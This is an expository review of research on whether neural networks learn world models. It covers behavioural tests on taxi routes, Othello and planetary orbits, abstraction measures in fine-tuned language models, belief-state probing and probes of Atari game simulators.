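*Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (Vafa, Chen and colleagues, 2024) tests a network by which sequences it accepts, without examining its activations. The paper treats the world as a finite set of states with fixed rules for moving between them. In its main example, the states are 4,580 intersections in Manhattan, and each step is a direction such as north or east. A network accepts a route if it gives every step a probability above a small threshold. It has recovered the map if, after any route, it accepts exactly the continuations that real streets allow.

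A network that always identified the legal next steps would meet this standard, because a route is legal if each of its steps is. But being right nearly all the time may still leave a network far short of it. Vafa and colleagues illustrate this with a version of Connect Four in which players drop discs into seven columns until the board is full. A program that always gives each column a probability of 1/7 uses no information about the state of the board. Yet if the board has 1,000 rows, the columns are rarely full, so the program's predictions are legal in more than 99% of states.

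Exposing such a program requires testing more than the next move. Suppose two six-row boards differ only in the first column, which holds two discs on one board and three on the other. That column has room for four more discs on the first board but only three on the second. No sequence of fewer than four moves is legal on one board and illegal on the other, so a test of the next move can't show whether a network tells them apart.

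Vafa and colleagues turn this into two tests. If two routes end at the same intersection, the network should accept the same continuations after both. If they end at different intersections and a continuation is legal from only one of them, the network should accept it after the route that ends there and reject it after the other. The Connect Four program always fails the second test because it accepts every continuation.

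The researchers trained transformers on directions for taxi journeys. The networks' top prediction was a legal turn almost every time, and they usually found the shortest route between two points. Their activations also appeared to encode the taxi's current location. But the networks did badly on the new tests. When the researchers reconstructed the street map that the networks' routes implied, it had streets with impossible orientations and flyovers across other streets. The networks' route planning broke down when the researchers forced them to take detours.

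A network can encode the taxi's location without encoding which streets leave every intersection. The location changes during a journey, so researchers can probe the activations for it, but the street map is fixed, so anything the network has learned about it must be stored in the weights. A successful location probe therefore meets the first requirement of the 2025 definition but gives little evidence that the network has learned the map.

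The two standards can also disagree in the other direction. Li, Viégas and Wattenberg note that a lookup table could predict every position in tic-tac-toe from the moves so far, and they don't think it would help to call this a model of the game. Yet a complete table of legal continuations would meet the behavioural standard perfectly. The choice of standard depends on the purpose. Someone who wants to rely on the network's routes should care about which streets it accepts. Explaining or editing its decisions requires knowing what it represents internally.

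### Learning something new about the same world

Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, propose a different behavioural test. If a network understands a world, it should use that understanding when it learns a new task from a few examples. For Othello, they gave every board a random label of 0 or 1 and retrained the network on a small sample D of games with these labels. They repeated this with many sets of random labels. Let m_D(x) be the retrained network's answer for a new game x. Two quantities matter:

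P(m_D(x) = m_D(x′)) when x and x′ lead to the same board

1 − P(m_D(x) = m_D(x′)) when they lead to different boards

The labels are random, so a board outside the sample has no correct label. But a network that bases its predictions on the board should make the same prediction for two games that reach the same board, and should not consistently do so for games that reach different boards. The table gives a score for each property, where 0 is uninformative and 1 is perfect, for networks that had learned to predict Othello moves and for networks that started from random weights.

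| Network | Same board: random start | Same board: trained on Othello | Different boards: random start | Different boards: trained on Othello |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple recurrent network | 0.23 | 0.63 | 0.99 | 0.80 |
| LSTM | 0.44 | 0.56 | 0.68 | 0.61 |
| Transformer | 0.71 | 0.70 | 0.84 | 0.62 |
| Mamba | 0.30 | 0.68 | 0.93 | 0.73 |
| Mamba-2 | 0.47 | 0.65 | 0.90 | 0.69 |

Learning Othello made four of the five networks, all but the transformer, treat games that reach the same board more alike. All five became worse at telling different boards apart. Vafa and colleagues explained this by comparing pairs of different boards. The networks were more likely to give two boards the same answer if the boards had the same legal moves. When the researchers retrained a network to draw the board, it often drew one with some squares wrong but exactly the right legal moves.

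This does not contradict the linear probe results. A transformer's activations nearly always identify the whole game, including the order of the moves. Retraining can use any of that information, even if the activations also represent the board in a convenient form. The test therefore measures what a network tends to build on when it learns something new, while the probes measure what can be read from its activations. The test also has the advantage of not depending on format: it gives the same result whether a board is described in terms of black and white or of mine and theirs, because it depends only on whether two boards are the same.

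The networks may also have been weaker than OthelloGPT, whose top prediction was a legal move 99.99% of the time. Vafa and colleagues give the figure for their networks as about 90% in one place and nearly 100% in another. Still, the scores seem to measure something useful, because networks with better scores also did better when retrained to predict real properties of the board, such as which colour had more discs.

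The more famous example concerns planets. Vafa and colleagues trained a transformer with 109 million parameters on 10 million simulated solar systems until it predicted the planets' positions with an R² above 0.9999. They then retrained it to predict the force on each planet. Newton's law gives this force as

F = G m₁m₂ / r²

where m₁ and m₂ are the masses of the sun and the planet and r is the distance between them. On our own solar system, with 1% of the true forces as training data, the network's predictions were poor. For a larger collection of solar systems, the researchers searched for a formula that summarised its predictions and got nonsense, such as a force proportional to cos(cos(2.19m₁)). Five samples of simulated systems gave five different formulas. A comparison model that received the true masses, positions and velocities recovered Newton's law each time.

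A network can predict orbits very well without using forces, as Johannes Kepler did when he described orbits as ellipses decades before Newton. *From Kepler to Newton* (2026) found that transformers given a long stretch of an orbit fitted an ellipse to it, while those given only the last two positions learned a Newtonian model. Two positions are too few to determine an ellipse, but they give the planet's position and approximate velocity, from which Newton's laws give the next position. Both kinds of network have some model of the world, so whether a network has "the" world model depends on which description of the world one means.

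The test on forces may have been partly unfair to the network, which had little chance of working out the planets' masses. The comparison model received them directly. The force on a light planet is proportional to the planet's mass, but its path around its sun hardly depends on that mass. The mass shows up mainly in how much the planet makes the sun wobble. The researchers rounded positions to steps of about 0.014 times the distance from the Earth to the Sun, and even Jupiter moves our Sun by less than that. The missing masses can't fully explain the failure, because three of the five formulas also left out the distance, and the network had good information about that.

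### Keeping only what the task needs

The networks that merged Othello boards with the same legal moves had kept roughly what their training task required. Li, Cao and Cheung looked for the same tendency in language models. They borrowed a way of classifying simplified states from reinforcement learning. Let s₁ and s₂ be two states of the world, and let a simplified description treat them as the same. How much the description preserves depends on what the two states must then have in common:

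- *World dynamics*: every action has the same reward and leads to the same simplified states with the same probabilities.
- *Action values*: Q\*(s₁, a) = Q\*(s₂, a) for every action a, where Q\* is the best total reward one can expect after taking that action.
- *Best action*: π\*(s₁) = π\*(s₂), where π\* is the optimal policy.

One test uses a task in which the model moves objects between containers to reach a target arrangement. In one example, the model is at a basket containing a creature and a letter, and the letter belongs elsewhere. A full description lists the contents of every container and the target for each. A shorter description, that the letter is the next object to move and is within reach, is enough to choose the next action.

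Fine-tuning raised Llama-2-13B's success rate from 3% to 88% and Mistral's from 2% to 92%. Li, Cao and Cheung found that the models that could do the task mainly kept the simplified variables needed to reach the goal, rather than the full state and its dynamics. Models that performed close to chance kept none of these well. The researchers suggest that this explains why earlier work found world states in some models and not in others. The task in Othello requires the colours of the discs, while a model that reads a story may never need the location of every object.

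Li, Cao and Cheung trained probes with a hidden layer on the activations for the last token, and treated the probes' scores as estimates of mutual information. But a language model's last vector almost always identifies the whole prompt, which determines the state of the containers. The information about the full state is therefore almost always still there, and a low score shows only that these probes had difficulty reading it. The later layers could also look up a container's contents in the activations for earlier tokens when needed.

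*When do Neural Networks Learn World Models?* (Zhang, Chen and Chen, 2025) presents a theoretical result that suggests when a network should prefer a fuller model. Many different functions fit the same data, so good performance alone cannot determine which one a network learns. Zhang, Chen and Chen assume that training favours simple solutions. They measure a function's complexity by writing it as a sum of products of input bits and counting the bits in the longest product. The xor of five bits, for example, has a complexity of five.

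A proof shows that, for a single task, computing the answer straight from the input is never more complex than working out the state of the world first. With many tasks, the network can work out the state once and use it for all of them. This is the simpler solution if the total complexity it saves exceeds d², where d is the number of bits in the state. For a ten-bit state, 34 tasks that each reduce complexity by 3 would be enough. Predicting which squares are legal in Othello resembles 60 tasks that depend on the same board state, which may help explain why OthelloGPT computes that state. But the proof assumes an idealised learner, and real training may not always find the simplest solution.

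### Belief states

In many processes nobody can know the exact state, and the best that an observer can have is a set of probabilities. In a hidden Markov process, an unseen state changes at random and produces a token at each step. Let η be the row of probabilities that an observer gives to the possible states, and let T⁽ˣ⁾ be a table of the chances of producing token x while moving from each state to each other state. After seeing x, an ideal observer changes these probabilities to

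η′ = ηT⁽ˣ⁾ / (ηT⁽ˣ⁾**1**)

where **1** is a column of ones. The denominator is the probability that the observer gave to x beforehand. The result, called a belief state, contains everything in the past that helps to predict the future.

If a process has three hidden states, each belief state is a point in a triangle, and for some processes the possible belief states form a fractal. In 2024 Adam Shai and colleagues trained transformers to predict the next token of such processes. They found a linear map from the activations to the belief states that reproduced the fractal, even though the training data didn't include the hidden states.

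Theorems about memory show that an agent with limited memory has to tell two histories apart if they call for different predictions later. But the theorems hold for any format of representation, and a transformer can often wait to distinguish the histories until the predictions differ. Take a process that repeats three steps: a random bit, a second random bit, and the xor of the two. The first bit doesn't help predict the second, but both are needed to predict the third. A recurrent network therefore has to remember the first bit while it predicts the second, whereas a transformer can look back at the first bit when it needs it.

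Shai and colleagues studied a process in which some belief states differ in ways that don't affect the next-token prediction. They found that the belief states, including these differences, were linearly readable from several transformer layers taken together. The networks had therefore computed more about the future than they needed to predict the next token.

The linear layout was also a discovery, though perhaps less surprising for some processes than for others. A transformer's last layer computes the logarithms of the next token's probabilities, up to a constant, as weighted sums of its activations. The probabilities themselves, rather than their logarithms, are linear in the belief state, so the task does not require beliefs to be linearly readable. But a logarithm is nearly linear over a short range. If a probability is spread evenly between 0.2 and 0.5, a linear function of its logarithm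 explains 99% of the variation. So when the next token's probabilities determine the belief, learning to predict the next token may be almost enough to produce a good linear fit. The xor process is better evidence, because its next-token probabilities do not fully determine the belief. In both cases, the linear fit alone does not show that later layers use the layout.

### Probing a simulator

In reinforcement learning, engineers build networks called world models to simulate an environment so that an agent can practise in it. Li, Viégas and Wattenberg point out that such a network need not contain a world model in their sense. It might predict the next picture without representing the objects in it.

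*What Do World Models Learn in RL?* (Zhang, 2026) probed two simulators of the Atari games Breakout and Pong. IRIS is a transformer that predicts pictures as a series of tokens, and DIAMOND is a diffusion model, which produces them by removing noise step by step. Linear probes could read object positions and the score from both, and probes with a hidden layer did only slightly better. When Zhang moved the activations along the probes' directions, the simulators' predictions changed in a related way. Some attention heads in IRIS also concentrated on the parts of the picture containing objects.

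This is good evidence for a simple map from activations to the state of the game, and some evidence that the simulators use it. The other two conditions are harder to meet here than in Othello, because the input and output are both pictures of the game. In Pong, the ball has a fixed brightness against a plain background, so a weighted sum of the pixels can give its position. Its velocity is the difference between two such sums from successive pictures. A linear probe on the raw pictures would be the natural control for whether a simulator had learned these variables. The same probe on its predicted pictures would test whether the variables were emergent.
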